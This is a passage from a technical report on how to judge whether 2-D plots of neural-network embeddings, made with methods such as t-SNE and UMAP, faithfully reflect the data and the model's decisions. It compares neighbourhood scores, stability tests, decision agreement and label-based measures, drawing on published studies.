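| D | (0.5, 10) | 0.5 | E | A | 3 | 3 |
| E | (2.7, 10) | 2.7 | D | B | 3 | 2 |
| F | (5.9, 10) | 5.9 | E | C | 3 | 2 |

The factor is 2 / (6 × 1 × 8) = 1/24. Each false neighbour has rank 3, which exceeds *k* by 2, so the six excesses add up to 12 and trustworthiness is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The lost neighbours exceed *k* by 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 9, so continuity is 1 − 9/24 = 0.625. A random layout of six points would score 0.5 on average, so the trustworthiness here is no better than chance.

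The two scores differ more when a layout tears something apart. For example, a layout might cut open a ring of six points, placed at the corners of a regular hexagon, and straighten it into a line. With *k* = 2, the point at each end of the line gains a false neighbour that was tied for third nearest on the hexagon, and loses a true neighbour that is now the farthest of the five other points on the line. Trustworthiness is 0.93 and continuity is 0.80.

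*In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* rates trustworthiness as more important than continuity, especially for small *k*. For embedding plots, which score matters more depends on the question. Someone who explains a single error by the inputs plotted around it needs trustworthiness, because it measures whether those inputs are true neighbours. If the question is whether a class falls into separate groups, continuity matters more, because a false gap separates true neighbours.

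Neither score is a percentage of correct neighbours. In a plot of 5,000 points with *k* = 7, trustworthiness would be 0.951 even if every plotted neighbour were false, as long as the false neighbours were on average the 250th closest in the original data. Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, report a t-SNE plot of the MNIST digits that also has a trustworthiness of 0.951, though only 44% of its plotted neighbours were true.

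Trustworthiness and continuity both use ranks, so they can't detect exaggerated gaps. Bergam and colleagues' impostor dataset of cells kept the order of all distances, but its clusters were far less distinct. Any plot therefore gets the same two scores against the impostor as against the real cells.

An analyst who runs PCA before t-SNE also has to choose whether to compare the plot with the original data or with the PCA output. A score based on the PCA output doesn't count the neighbours that PCA lost. In the single-cell data discussed earlier, PCA caused much of the total loss.

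### Stress, steadiness and cohesiveness

*Stress* compares distances instead of ranks. If δᵢⱼ is the distance between two embeddings and *d*ᵢⱼ the distance between their positions in the plot, normalised stress is

Σ(δᵢⱼ − *d*ᵢⱼ)² / Σδᵢⱼ²,

summed over all pairs. Zero is the best value. Machado dos Reis (2026), in *Neural Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization*, calls the word "normalised" a misnomer, because the score has no upper limit. It also depends on the size of the drawing. A plot that reproduced every distance perfectly but at twice the scale would have a stress of 1. Scale-normalised stress fixes this by first multiplying the plotted distances by the factor that fits best, which would bring the enlarged plot back to 0.

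Stress does respond to exaggerated gaps. But t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve distances, so a poor score is expected and is little evidence of whether their clusters are real.

*Steadiness* and *cohesiveness* apply the ideas behind trustworthiness and continuity to whole clusters. Steadiness is high if clusters in the plot are also clusters in the original space. Cohesiveness is high if the original clusters stay together in the plot. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara, 2026) points out that both scores rely on random sampling, so they can vary between calculations for the same plot.

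### Flags for single points

A score averaged over the whole plot can hide a badly distorted region. Trustworthiness, continuity and similar scores can also be calculated for each point, and an analyst can colour the points by their values. There is no obvious cut-off for a bad value, though several methods try to supply one.

EMBEDR measures how well a layout represents each point and compares this with results for data without real structure (an empirical null). It gives each point a p-value, and a large one means that the layout represents the point no better than chance would. scDEED, developed for single-cell data, gets its baseline from permuted data and labels each point trustworthy, intermediate or dubious. A dubious point's position relative to others is not reliable enough to interpret.

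neMDBD treats the layout method as a map from vectors to positions and looks for places where this map breaks. Each point gets a singularity score. A high score means that the point lies near a break, where a small change in its vector could make it jump to another part of the plot.

Chang, Zikry and Allen (2026), in *MEDAL*, use a different test: how much of the original vector can a neural network recover from the point's position? They first split the data and run the projection method on the training part only. They then train two networks together. An encoder *e* learns to turn each vector *z* into its position *y* in the finished plot, and a decoder *d* learns to turn the position back into the vector. Training minimises

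λ · average of ‖*e*(*z*) − *y*‖² + average of ‖*z* − *d*(*e*(*z*))‖²,

with λ large enough to make the encoder match the plot almost exactly. Chang and colleagues rescale every plot to a typical radius of 1 and accept a run only if the first average falls to 0.000009 or less, which means a typical error of about 0.3% of that radius. If the match were looser, the second average would mix information lost by the plot with mistakes made by the encoder.

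The encoder can also place new inputs on the plot, so the reconstruction error can be measured on data the projection method never received. A high error at a point means its two coordinates are not enough to recover its vector. To check the procedure, Chang and colleagues applied MEDAL to PCA with purely linear networks. The errors exactly matched those of PCA, so the procedure added no error in this test.

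They tested MEDAL on the pixels of 10,000 MNIST images. For UMAP, they chose an `n_neighbors` of 35 based on the error on held-out images. With 6 neighbours, the plot of the training images had sharper clusters, but some held-out digits landed far from the rest of their class. With 186, several classes were squeezed together. All three plots looked plausible, so an analyst choosing by eye could easily have preferred the one with 6 neighbours.

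Chang and colleagues then compared UMAP, t-SNE, PHATE, spectral embedding and PCA on the same images, tuning the settings of each method that had any. UMAP had low held-out error, while PCA and spectral embedding retained less information. This ranks the methods by how well the pixels can be rebuilt. The ranking could differ for a classifier's embeddings, and testing that would require using those embeddings as input.

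The digits with the highest errors were mostly ambiguous, atypical or badly written. This makes a flag harder to interpret, because an unusual image may be hard to rebuild from any two numbers, even if the plot puts it in a sensible place. This may also explain why the same few specialised cell types from the freshwater polyp *Hydra* had high errors in a UMAP plot and in t-SNE plots with very different perplexities.

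Chang and colleagues also compared MEDAL with the other three methods on the *Hydra* data, which has about 25,000 cells. They used each method to select a perplexity for t-SNE.

| Method | Output for each point | Selected perplexity | Computing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDAL | Reconstruction error | 499 | 43 |
| neMDBD | Singularity score | 5 | 63 |
| EMBEDR | p-value | 4,999 | 110 |
| scDEED | Trustworthy, intermediate or dubious | 4,999 | 351 |

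Chang and colleagues prefer their own plot because it shows the three main cell lineages and places held-out cells in the right ones. They found the plot at perplexity 5 fragmented and the one at 4,999 too compressed. But nobody knows the correct perplexity for these data, and each method used its own implementation of t-SNE. The comparison shows most clearly that four reasonable definitions of reliability led to perplexities that differed by as much as a thousandfold.

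Unlike the other scores, MEDAL may also help detect new data that don't belong on an existing plot. Chang and colleagues trained it on retina cells from one macaque, then added cells from a second animal. These landed in displaced positions and had higher errors than new cells from the first animal. For a classifier, such errors could flag inputs that don't belong, which matters because UMAP can place even random points among the known groups. Chang and colleagues stress that MEDAL does not prove a plot correct, because it reproduces the layout even if the layout has removed meaningful variation.

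### Is the fault in the graph or in the layout?

An analyst can't tell from a low score what went wrong. t-SNE and UMAP first find each point's neighbours and then place the points, and either step can split a class that should stay together. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) separate the two causes by testing the neighbour graph before placing the points. Their scores need a label for every point.

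*Precision* is the share of a point's total edge weight that goes to points with the same label. Low precision means that the graph will pull different classes together. *Recall* measures whether the graph connects points with the same label well enough. It is

*TP* / (*TP* + α*F*₁ + (1 − α)*F*₀),

where *TP* is the number of neighbours with the same label as the point. *F*₁ counts the points with that label that are not direct neighbours. *F*₀ counts only those that can't be reached at all by moving along edges between points with that label. The analyst chooses α between 0 and 1. At α = 0, a class gets full recall as soon as it forms one connected piece. At α = 1, every pair in the class must be directly connected.

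Van der Hoorn and colleagues illustrate this with three well-separated clusters of 50 points. At perplexity 2, t-SNE's graph had perfect precision but very low recall, and the plot broke each cluster into many small pieces. At perplexity 5, each cluster was one connected piece. At perplexity 68, all points within a cluster were directly connected and precision was still perfect. It then fell to 0.92 at perplexity 80 and 0.37 at 149, where most of the graph's weight connected points in different clusters. They could calculate all of this without drawing a plot.

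They also used the scores to identify a false gap in one UMAP plot of 19,029 nerve fibres from a brain, labelled as eight bundles. In the plot, one bundle appeared to cut another in two. The divided bundle had very high recall at α = 0, so nearly all of it was connected in the graph, and the split had to come from the layout. A second run with the same settings did not show the split. However, some points had lower precision, which meant that the two bundles were in fact close to each other.

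The largest bundle also appeared in several pieces, but its recall was close to 0. The graph itself was fragmented because 15 neighbours per point were too few to connect such a large class, so running UMAP again with another seed would not have fixed this.

The same test could be applied to the earlier retinal plot, in which scans with one disease fell into three groups. If the graph connected all three, the layout probably created the separation. But at α = 0 a single edge is enough to join two groups, so high recall doesn't rule out a real division crossed by only a few edges. An analyst should also check a higher α or count the edges between the groups. For UMAP, it would make sense to count edges when calculating precision too, since Damrich and Hamprecht found that the edges' weights hardly affect the layout.

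Low precision can also mean that the labels don't match the structure of the data. In recordings of six human activities, van der Hoorn and colleagues found that 97% of one activity's edge weight was within that activity. The other five activities formed two strongly connected groups, one of three and one of two. The graph therefore suggested three clusters, so no layout setting could be expected to show six.

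### Does the pattern survive small changes in the data?

All the scores so far apply to one layout of one dataset. Repeating the run with other random seeds tests how much the layout depends on the seed, but the plot might also have looked different with a slightly different sample of inputs.

DynamicViz tests how stable a layout is by bootstrap resampling. It repeatedly draws a new dataset of the same size from the original with replacement, so some points appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. It makes a layout of each new dataset, rescales the layouts, and calculates how much the distance between two points varies across them. If the distance between two groups varies a lot, the plot is poor evidence of how they are related.

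Hasan and colleagues extend this idea. They change the data in three ways, and instead of comparing layouts with each other, they score each layout against the changed data it came from:

- **Resampling** draws between 90% and 110% of the original number of points, with replacement.
- **Outlier duplication** copies up to 10% of the points, favouring those that an outlier detector finds most unusual.
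- **Noise** adds random values of up to about 2% of the range of the data.

They made ten altered copies of each dataset at each strength of change, and ran t-SNE and UMAP on each copy with five seeds. With seven strengths of noise, for example, each method produced 350 layouts per dataset. The five datasets had 1,440 to 6,188 points and included MNIST, newsgroup posts and two sets of cells. They also tested PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to preserve all distances. They measured trustworthiness, continuity, steadiness, cohesiveness and scale-normalised stress. Because an average can hide local problems, they also reported the scores of the 10% of points that varied most.

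t-SNE generally scored higher than UMAP on trustworthiness and continuity, but it was sensitive to different changes in different datasets. Both scores fell for the newsgroup posts as the samples became smaller, and for the cells of *C. elegans* as noise increased. In the *C. elegans* plot, noise at a strength of 0.02 made separate paths of cell development run together in the middle. In a set of 2,700 blood cells, duplicating outliers equal to 2% of the data made one cell type spread into another.

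t-SNE's trustworthiness for the blood cells remained above UMAP's at every strength, even as it fell. Someone who wants the more faithful neighbours should therefore still prefer t-SNE here. But they shouldn't rely on the boundary between those two cell types, and a high trustworthiness score on the original data would not have warned them.

PCA was also sensitive to outliers. When Hasan and colleagues duplicated outliers in the *C. elegans* data, continuity for the most variable points fell from 0.87 to 0.76. Copies equal to 1% of the data were enough to hide all but one of the previously visible developmental paths. This is compatible with the stability of PCA in Bergam and colleagues' test, because the point they added at the average adds nothing to the variance, while outliers add a lot.

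Duplicating outliers improved the scores for MDS, so Hasan and colleagues tried it as a preprocessing step, adding half as many copies as there were points in the dataset. On the unchanged *C. elegans* data, this raised trustworthiness from 0.71 to 0.77 and continuity from 0.85 to 0.89. They haven't tested whether duplicating random points would work as well, or whether duplicating outliers helps with other data.

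Better scores did not always mean clearer patterns. On the original *C. elegans* data, MDS scored better than PCA on most measures, but several developmental paths were easier to see in the PCA plot. Distances between layouts can also be misleading. In a comparison with DynamicViz, distances varied much more between UMAP layouts than between t-SNE layouts, although the two methods had similar average trustworthiness.

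Hasan and colleagues don't set a threshold for how much change is unacceptable, because that depends on what the plot is for. Their noise and outlier duplication tests on the *C. elegans* data took only 43 minutes each, on average, on a fast laptop. Even a stable pattern may be false, because resampling, like changing the seed, doesn't remove effects of the method itself, such as UMAP's squashed ring.

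### High scores for meaningless plots

Machado and colleagues at Utrecht University tested whether a plot can score well without showing anything useful. They started with an ordinary layout and trained a network to predict each point's score, such as its trustworthiness, from its data and position. They then trained a second network to place the points where the predicted score was highest. For the first ten rounds, they also trained it to reproduce the original layout, but after that they trained it only to raise the predicted score.

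They ran this on six datasets with four projection methods, five targets (four different scores, and all four together) and four neighbourhood sizes, 480 experiments in total, and calculated 17 common scores for each result. Many of the new plots looked useless, with points piled up at the edges and classes on top of each other. In one plot of smartphone motion data, the points had collapsed towards a corner, but trustworthiness was only 0.02 lower than in the original t-SNE plot.

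The table shows the results on MNIST when trustworthiness was the target. Distance consistency is the share of points that lie closer to the centre of their own class than to the centre of any other class.

| Original layout | Trustworthiness | Share of neighbours that are true | Distance consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | 0.951 → 0.935 | 44% → 34% | 0.804 → 0.515 |
| UMAP | 0.940 → 0.931 | 41% → 35% | 0.845 → 0.526 |
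| Isomap | 0.763 → 0.910 | 15% → 29% | 0.494 → 0.272 |

Machado and colleagues also made some of these plots look more natural by connecting nearby points with simulated springs and letting the springs pull for five steps. This produced rings, dumbbells and clouds of outliers that don't exist in the data, but on the whole changed the scores very little. An analyst who relied on the scores could mistake these shapes for real structure.

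Machado and colleagues conclude that a low score is a good reason to reject a plot, but a high score is not enough to accept one. They point out that very different plots can have the same trustworthiness, just as very different datasets can have the same mean and variance. Machado dos Reis, whose thesis includes these experiments, adds that most scores describe either small neighbourhoods or the entire plot. Such scores barely measure patterns of intermediate size, which are the ones people mostly see.

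The experiments show only that such plots are possible. The plots were built to score well, and Machado and colleagues consider it unlikely, though not impossible, that ordinary use would produce one. The method also failed on a dataset with only 57 dimensions, where the scores consistently dropped. The Isomap row can also be read as an improvement, because the new plot looks worse but twice as many of its neighbours are true, which makes it more faithful by that standard.

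Machado and colleagues recommend combining scores that measure different things. The clearest warnings came from distance consistency, the share of true neighbours, the share of neighbours with the same label, and the correlation between original and plotted distances. None was reliable on its own, and each improved in some of the misleading plots. Distance consistency and the share of neighbours with the same label also depend on class labels, so they can fall just because a class was never a single cluster in the data.

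### The decision is missing from the comparison

In the three-coordinate example, a plot of *a* and *b* passes nearly all of these tests, although it shows nothing about the model's decision. If one of the 500 points has a different nearest neighbour in the plot, and that neighbour was originally its second nearest, trustworthiness at *k* = 1 is 0.999996. Stress is almost zero. MEDAL could recover *a* and *b* from the plot but not *s*, and losing *s* would add about 1 to an average squared error that could be as high as 167,000. Resampling the data or adding a little noise would leave the scores just as good.

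The six points in two rows show the same problem on a smaller scale. With the rows 10 units apart, the layout that drops the second coordinate scores 0.5 and 0.625 on the two measures. With the rows 0.1 apart, it scores 1 on both, even if the model's decision depends entirely on which row a point is in.

All these scores use the distances between embeddings as the ground truth. They can therefore detect drift introduced when a method flattens the embeddings, but not drift already present because those distances don't reflect the model's decisions. Detecting the second kind requires information from the model itself, starting with its predictions.

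## Testing whether neighbours in the picture share the model's decision

The simplest check that uses the model's predictions is whether points close together in a plot receive the same predicted class. If they mostly don't, readers can't judge from a point's position how the model classifies it. If they do, the plot matches the model's decisions, but the reasons may have little to do with the features the model used to make them.

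### Decision agreement

Let *ŷ*ᵢ be the class that the model predicts for input *i*. For each point, find the *k* nearest other points in the plane and take the most common predicted class among them. *Decision agreement* is the share of points for which this vote matches the model's own prediction:

*A* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ **1**[vote of the *k* nearest neighbours of *i* = *ŷ*ᵢ],

where **1**[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This is the accuracy of a leave-one-out nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point a class based on the other points alone. True labels play no part, so a model that is wrong about every input can still score 100%.

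The score should be compared with the agreement expected by chance. For a random layout and *k* = 1, this is Σ *p*_c², where *p*_c is the share of points with predicted class *c*. It equals 10% for ten classes of equal size, but 82% for two classes with shares of 90% and 10%. A vote among more neighbours favours the larger class, so at *k* = 5 the same two classes give about 89%. An analyst can estimate the chance level for any *k* by shuffling the predicted labels among the points and recalculating the score.

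A high average can also hide failures near the decision boundary. Suppose 950 of 1,000 points lie deep inside their classes and all match the vote, while the 50 points near the boundary match only half the time. The score is 97.5%, but the plot is no help with the inputs the model finds hardest. It therefore makes sense to calculate a second score for points near the boundary, such as the closest tenth, while still letting all points vote. With a linear readout, the distance from an embedding *z* in class *i* to the boundary with class *j* is

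[(*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ) · *z* + (*c*ᵢ − *c*ⱼ)] / ‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ‖,

and the smallest of these distances shows how close the point is to changing class. At *k* = 1, the chance level becomes Σ *q*_c*p*_c, where *q*_c is the share of class *c* among the selected points. Even a faithful plot will score below 100% here, because some true neighbours of these points lie across the boundary.

The same score calculated among neighbours in embedding space is a fairer standard than 100%. If agreement is high there but low in the plane, the layout has lost that agreement. If it is low in both, the distances between embeddings don't reflect the model's decision, and preserving them better won't help. The three-coordinate example scores about 50% in both, which is chance, although its plot passes nearly every test of neighbourhood preservation.

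### DeepView's classifier-based distance

In *DeepView*, Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019) used decision agreement to evaluate a projection method that takes the classifier into account. Their model was ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier that correctly classified 91.7% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They plotted 300 random test images and set *k* to 5.

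With UMAP on ordinary pixel distances, agreement was 18.3% (55 of the 300 images), where chance would give about 30 images. With UMAP on a distance taken partly from the classifier, agreement was 96.3% (289 images).

The classifier-based distance starts from the difference between two predictions. If *p* and *q* are two lists of class probabilities and *m* is their average, the Jensen-Shannon distance is

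*d*_JS(*p*, *q*) = √[(KL(*p*‖*m*) + KL(*q*‖*m*)) / 2],

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that t-SNE also uses. Comparing only the predictions for two images would place all images with the same prediction at a single point. It would also ignore any other class that lies between them. Schulz and colleagues therefore move from one image to the other along a straight line in *n* equal steps and add up the changes:

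*d*(*x*, *y*) = Σₜ [(1 − λ) *d*_JS(*f*(*x*ₜ₋₁), *f*(*x*ₜ)) + λ‖*x*ₜ₋₁ − *x*ₜ‖].

Here *x*₀ is the first image, *x*ₙ is the second, and *f* gives the model's class probabilities. The weight λ on ordinary distance was 0.65.

Suppose a model with two classes gives both images a 90% probability of "ship", but gives the blend halfway between them only 10%. Comparing only the two end predictions gives a distance of 0, while adding up the changes in prediction over many small steps from one image to the other gives about 1.31. If the probability stays at 90% throughout the blend, the prediction term is 0 and only ordinary distance separates the images.

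This construction is closely related to the Fisher metric, which measures how quickly the predicted probabilities change as the input moves in a given direction. If λ is 0 and the path is the shortest one instead of a straight line, the Fisher distance is exactly √8 times the DeepView distance. Movement in directions that can't change the probabilities then adds nothing to the distance, which fixes the main fault of Euclidean distance. Euclidean distance still has to be part of the mixture, because otherwise most of the variation within each class would disappear from the plot.

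The straight line is an approximation that saves computing time. It can pass through another class's region that a curved path would avoid, and the points along it are blends of two photographs, which may be unlike anything the network was trained on.

The weight of 0.65 is also hard to interpret, because the formula adds quantities with different units. In a two-class model, a single crossing from full confidence in one class to full confidence in the other adds at most 1.11 to the prediction term, or 0.39 after weighting. If the two images lie 20 apart in pixel space, ordinary distance adds 13 after weighting, so the predictions hardly matter. Rescaling the pixels so that the images lie 0.02 apart reduces that 13 to 0.013, and the predictions then determine almost all of the total.

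### Agreement without the predictions

The 18.3% came from pixel distances, so it shows that input geometry is a poor guide to this network's decisions, but not how well a plot of the network's embeddings would reflect them. *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs* (Roberts, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on that question, from seven text classification tasks with the older language model BERT.

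The table compares three ways of training. In the first row, BERT stayed fixed and only a new readout was trained on the task. In the other rows, training also changed BERT, either for one task or for all seven together. Each plot showed 250 texts that the classifier had not trained on, again with *k* = 5.

| Model | Agreement with UMAP on embedding distances | Agreement with predictions mixed in (λ = 0.8) |
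|---|---|---|
| BERT fixed, new readout | 73% | 98% |
| BERT trained on one task | 98% | 98% |
| BERT trained on all tasks | 99% | 99% |

When BERT was fine-tuned on a single task, the readout was one linear layer, so these were ordinary plots of the last embedding before the class scores. Neighbours in these plots almost always received the same decision from the model, even though the plots were made without using its predictions. Agreement can be high even when the model is inaccurate. On a task about whether one text follows from another, the single-task model was right 68% of the time, but agreement was 96.4%.

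The 73% for the fixed model is an average over four tasks. Roberts and colleagues left out the other three because the classifier did no better than chance on them. On those three, agreement was between 96.8% and 100%, even with embedding distances alone. The classifier probably gave almost every text the same answer, so neighbours would almost always share an answer in any layout. Shuffling the labels would reveal this, because agreement would stay almost as high.

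### Agreement that the method builds in

DeepView's score of 96.3% is partly circular, because the distance includes the predictions used to compute the score. Schulz and colleagues also chose λ by trying values from 0.2 to 0.8 and keeping the largest that didn't noticeably reduce agreement. The result confirms that UMAP preserved the information they put into the distance, but it isn't evidence that the network's embeddings are arranged the same way.

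The jump from 73% to 98% for the fixed BERT model has the same problem. Roberts and colleagues take it as a sign that the embeddings contain the information for the task but aren't organised around it. That is probably right, but the classifier's accuracy is stronger evidence. The classifier reached 80% on film reviews using only those embeddings, so they must contain information about sentiment.

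To see how much agreement the method creates by itself, one could use an untrained network's predictions to calculate the distances, then score the plot on those same predictions. If agreement were still far above chance, a high score for the trained network would be weak evidence of what it had learned. This test is a proposal, and this report has no published results to compare it with.

Building in the predictions can still be useful when the goal is to display a decision that the analyst already knows. Jorgensen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems*, do so with a linear projection that minimises

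α · (error in rebuilding the data) + (1 − α) · (error in rebuilding the classifier's scores).

At α = 1 this is PCA. The PCA map of a set of chemical compounds barely separated toxic from non-toxic molecules, and a classifier trained on the map labelled every molecule non-toxic. The boundary between the two groups became clearer as α decreased.

Jorgensen and colleagues argue that any relationship between an ordinary projection and the property of interest is "purely coincidental". That claim is reasonable for fixed chemical descriptors, which nobody has adjusted to predict toxicity, but too strong for embeddings from a network trained on the task, as the BERT results show.

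### Comparing lists of neighbours

Even if a plot is made without the model's predictions, high agreement between neighbours may come from similarities already present in the inputs. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, compared a network's prediction for each of 1,000 test images with the label of the nearest training image, using the full vectors at several layers. For CIFAR-10, the two matched for 32.8% of images at the first layer and 88.1% at the last. For MNIST digits, they matched for 96.2% at the first layer and 99.8% at the last. Agreement of 96%, which would be high for CIFAR-10, would therefore be unremarkable for MNIST.

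Yadav and Chaudhuri infer that when agreement approaches 100% on many samples, the nearest-neighbour classifier and the network have nearly the same decision boundary. But if few test images lie near the boundary, the two classifiers can agree on almost all test images and still have different boundaries.

A more detailed control is to measure the *overlap* between two spaces, which is the share of each point's *k* nearest neighbours that they have in common. For *n* points, unrelated spaces have an expected overlap of *k*/(*n* − 1). If both spaces group the inputs by class but arrange the points within each class independently, the expected overlap rises to about *k* divided by the class size. For 5,000 points in ten equal classes and *k* = 10, the two values are 0.2% and 2%, so an overlap of 2% can come from shared classes alone.

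Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, used this measure to follow 90,000 photographs through ResNet-152. The overlap with the neighbours in the raw pixels had vanished by about layer 34. The overlap with the neighbours at the output stayed close to zero until layer 142, then rose to 35% at layer 151 and 73% at layer 152. For about a hundred layers, an image's neighbours had little in common with those in either the input or the output, so a low overlap with the input is not enough to show that a layer is organised around the decision.

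Doimo and colleagues also found a few simple images at layer 34, such as dots on plain backgrounds, that were neighbours of many others. One appeared in 75,663 of the 90,000 neighbour lists. Bergam and colleagues deliberately added central points to disrupt t-SNE plots, but this result suggests that some layers contain such points naturally.

Even after training, a network's outputs can resemble its inputs more than its targets. Collell and Moens (2018), in *Do Neural Network Cross-Modal Mappings Really Bridge Modalities?*, trained networks to turn vectors for images into vectors for words or texts, and the reverse. In one test, the outputs shared 62% of their ten nearest neighbours with the inputs and only 27% with the correct targets. The outputs were closer to the inputs than to the targets in every combination of data and features they tested. These networks were not classifiers, but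 the result shows that much of the inputs' neighbourhood structure can survive training.

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) applies the same measure to transformers. Roberts and colleagues used the measure to compare plots of differently trained BERT models and found similar relationships when they repeated the comparison on the original embeddings.

To check a single plot, one can calculate how much each point's neighbours in the plot overlap with its neighbours in the input, embedding and class-score spaces. This combination of comparisons is this report's own, but it uses only the published overlap measure. If the plot shares many neighbours with the input space, its agreement with the model's decisions may come from the geometry of the inputs. Raw class scores are better than probabilities for this check because a confident model gives nearly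 identical probabilities to most inputs in a class, so the order of their neighbours means little.

### Repeating the plot with an untrained network

Another control is to repeat the plot with an untrained network, as Birchfield did for cats and cars, since training can't explain any grouping that appears there. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues made t-SNE plots of 2,000 test images before and after training. They measured *neighbourhood hit*, the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours that have the same true label.

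For MNIST, the score was 89.1% for the raw pixels. For the last hidden layer, it was 83.8% before training and 98.4% after. Chance is about 10%, so the untrained network had more than four fifths of the trained network's advantage over chance. For SVHN, a harder dataset of house-number photographs, the score rose from 20.9% to 67%. Clean groups in a plot are therefore much better evidence of learning for SVHN than for MNIST.

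Random networks can preserve finer relationships too. Collell and Moens passed word vectors through untrained networks and compared the similarities between the outputs with people's ratings of word pairs. On one standard set of ratings, the correlation was 0.632 both before and after the vectors passed through the network. *Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens* (2025) plots the weights that a digit classifier effectively applies to each image. Even before training, these weights form separate groups for different styles of the digit 1.

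These published comparisons use true labels or human ratings. To test decision agreement instead, an analyst should score both plots against the trained model's predictions, because an untrained network's predictions are arbitrary. The difference between the two scores measures how much training improved agreement. It doesn't measure how much of the trained plot comes from input geometry, since training may discard the original arrangement and build a similar one from other features.

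### Separating a suspected feature from the class

If a feature always occurs with one class, no score on ordinary test images can distinguish the feature from the class. For Birchfield's model, which was trained on cars with a white square and cats without one, a better test set would have the square on half the cats and half the cars.

The table shows what would happen in a constructed, idealised case where the plot forms two clean groups and the model follows a single feature without error.

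| Model decides by | Plot groups images by | Agreement if only cars have the square | Agreement if half of each class has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Square | 100% | 100% |
| Animal or car | Animal or car | 100% | 100% |
| Animal or car | Square | 100% | 50% |
| Square | Animal or car | 100% | 50% |

The analyst can detect that a plot groups the images by something the model ignores with the changed test set, but not with the ordinary one, where agreement is 100% in all four cases. If agreement stays at 100% on the changed images, the analyst has to check whether the model's predictions on them follow the square or the object to find out which feature it uses, and this doesn't require a plot.

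Schulz and colleagues ran a related experiment with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They added a small pattern to some training images of one class and relabelled these images as another class. The network was still 90% accurate on unaltered images. In a plot of 600 test images, 20 of which had the pattern, some bags landed beside the trousers. These bags had the pattern in the corner, and the network classified them as trousers. The planted pattern separated the true class from the prediction, as a good test should. But their layout used the predictions, so it would tend to place these bags near the trousers regardless of the embeddings.

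Rauber and colleagues noticed that each digit in their plots of house numbers formed two clusters, one for dark digits on light backgrounds and one for light digits on dark backgrounds. To test this pattern, they filtered the images so that only the edges remained and trained the networks again. The double clusters disappeared, and accuracy rose by almost 4 percentage points for the simpler network and by 0.65 points for the better one.

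This is good evidence that brightness caused the split, and it shows how a plot can lead to a useful hypothesis. But because the evidence comes from new networks, it doesn't show whether the original networks' decisions depended on brightness. A more direct test would be to invert the colours of the test images and check whether the original networks' predictions change.

### What agreement misses within a class

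Decision agreement uses only the predicted class, so it can detect a plot that mixes classes the model separates, but it ignores all structure within a class. A layout could split one class into three groups that the model doesn't distinguish and still score 100%.

*Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (2021) describes a natural example. A network trained on Fashion-MNIST had to recognise bags but gained nothing from telling two kinds of bag apart. In t-SNE plots of successive layers, the distinction between the two kinds weakened or disappeared. A plot showing one group of bags could have the same decision agreement as a plot showing two, although readers would draw different conclusions from them about how the network represents bags.

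Neighbours can also share a prediction without being responsible for it. Yadav and Chaudhuri removed the nearest training images of each test image and retrained the network. For CIFAR-10, removing one neighbour changed 21.2% of the predictions, while removing 20 changed 19.5%. For MNIST, no more than 1% changed in any test. If the neighbours were responsible for the predictions, removing more of them should have had a larger effect. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images contained enough information. They always removed at least one image, so the experiment doesn't show how many predictions would change from retraining alone.

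### Classes are not clusters

Many evaluations use true classes instead of the model's predictions and treat clear separation between classes in the plane as a sign of a good projection. In *Classes are Not Clusters*, Jeon and colleagues object that this assumes the classes were well separated before the projection. If two classes overlap in the original space, a plot that forces them apart scores higher than a faithful one. They credit Michaël Aupetit with first identifying the problem, in *Sanity check for class-coloring-based evaluation of dimension reduction techniques*.

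*MAPLE* (2026), which introduces a new projection method, acknowledges this objection but still relies on 17 label-based scores, on the grounds that its datasets have well-defined classes. This only partly answers the objection, because people can agree completely on which class each input belongs to even if the classes don't form clusters. For example, the six human activities that van der Hoorn and colleagues examined had clear labels, but their neighbour graph suggested three groups.

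Poor class separation in a plot is also weak evidence that a classifier is inaccurate. Rauber and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of a network that classified 78.7% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. The plot's average neighbourhood hit was 53.4%, so the readout distinguished the classes much better than the plot did.

Jeon and colleagues propose measuring separation in both spaces and scoring the change. For each pair of classes, let *M* be the separation in the original space and *M*′ the separation in the plane, both between 0 and 1. Then

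Label-Trustworthiness = 1 − average of max(0, *M* − *M*′),

Label-Continuity = 1 − average of max(0, *M*′ − *M*).

Suppose three pairs of classes have original separations of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and the plot changes them to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Label-Trustworthiness is 0.93 because the third pair's separation fell by 0.2. Label-Continuity is lower, at 0.83, because the second pair's separation rose by 0.5. A score based on the plot alone would improve because of that exaggerated gap.

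In one experiment, researchers kept a picture of six separate discs fixed while they gradually pushed together the six groups of 100-dimensional data it was supposed to represent. Silhouette scores for the picture stayed the same, while Label-Continuity fell. The fall depended on how they measured separation, and with one measure it came only shortly before the groups overlapped completely.

They require a measure of separation that stays the same when a constant is added to every distance, because distances tend to become more alike in high dimensions for reasons unrelated to clusters. The silhouette score doesn't meet this requirement. But measures that do may miss much of the exaggeration that Bergam and colleagues describe, because their impostor datasets differ from the originals by a constant added to every squared distance.

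An analyst could also calculate both scores with the model's predicted classes, to check whether a gap between two of those classes existed in the embeddings before the projection. This would be a useful addition to decision agreement, which doesn't measure the width of gaps.

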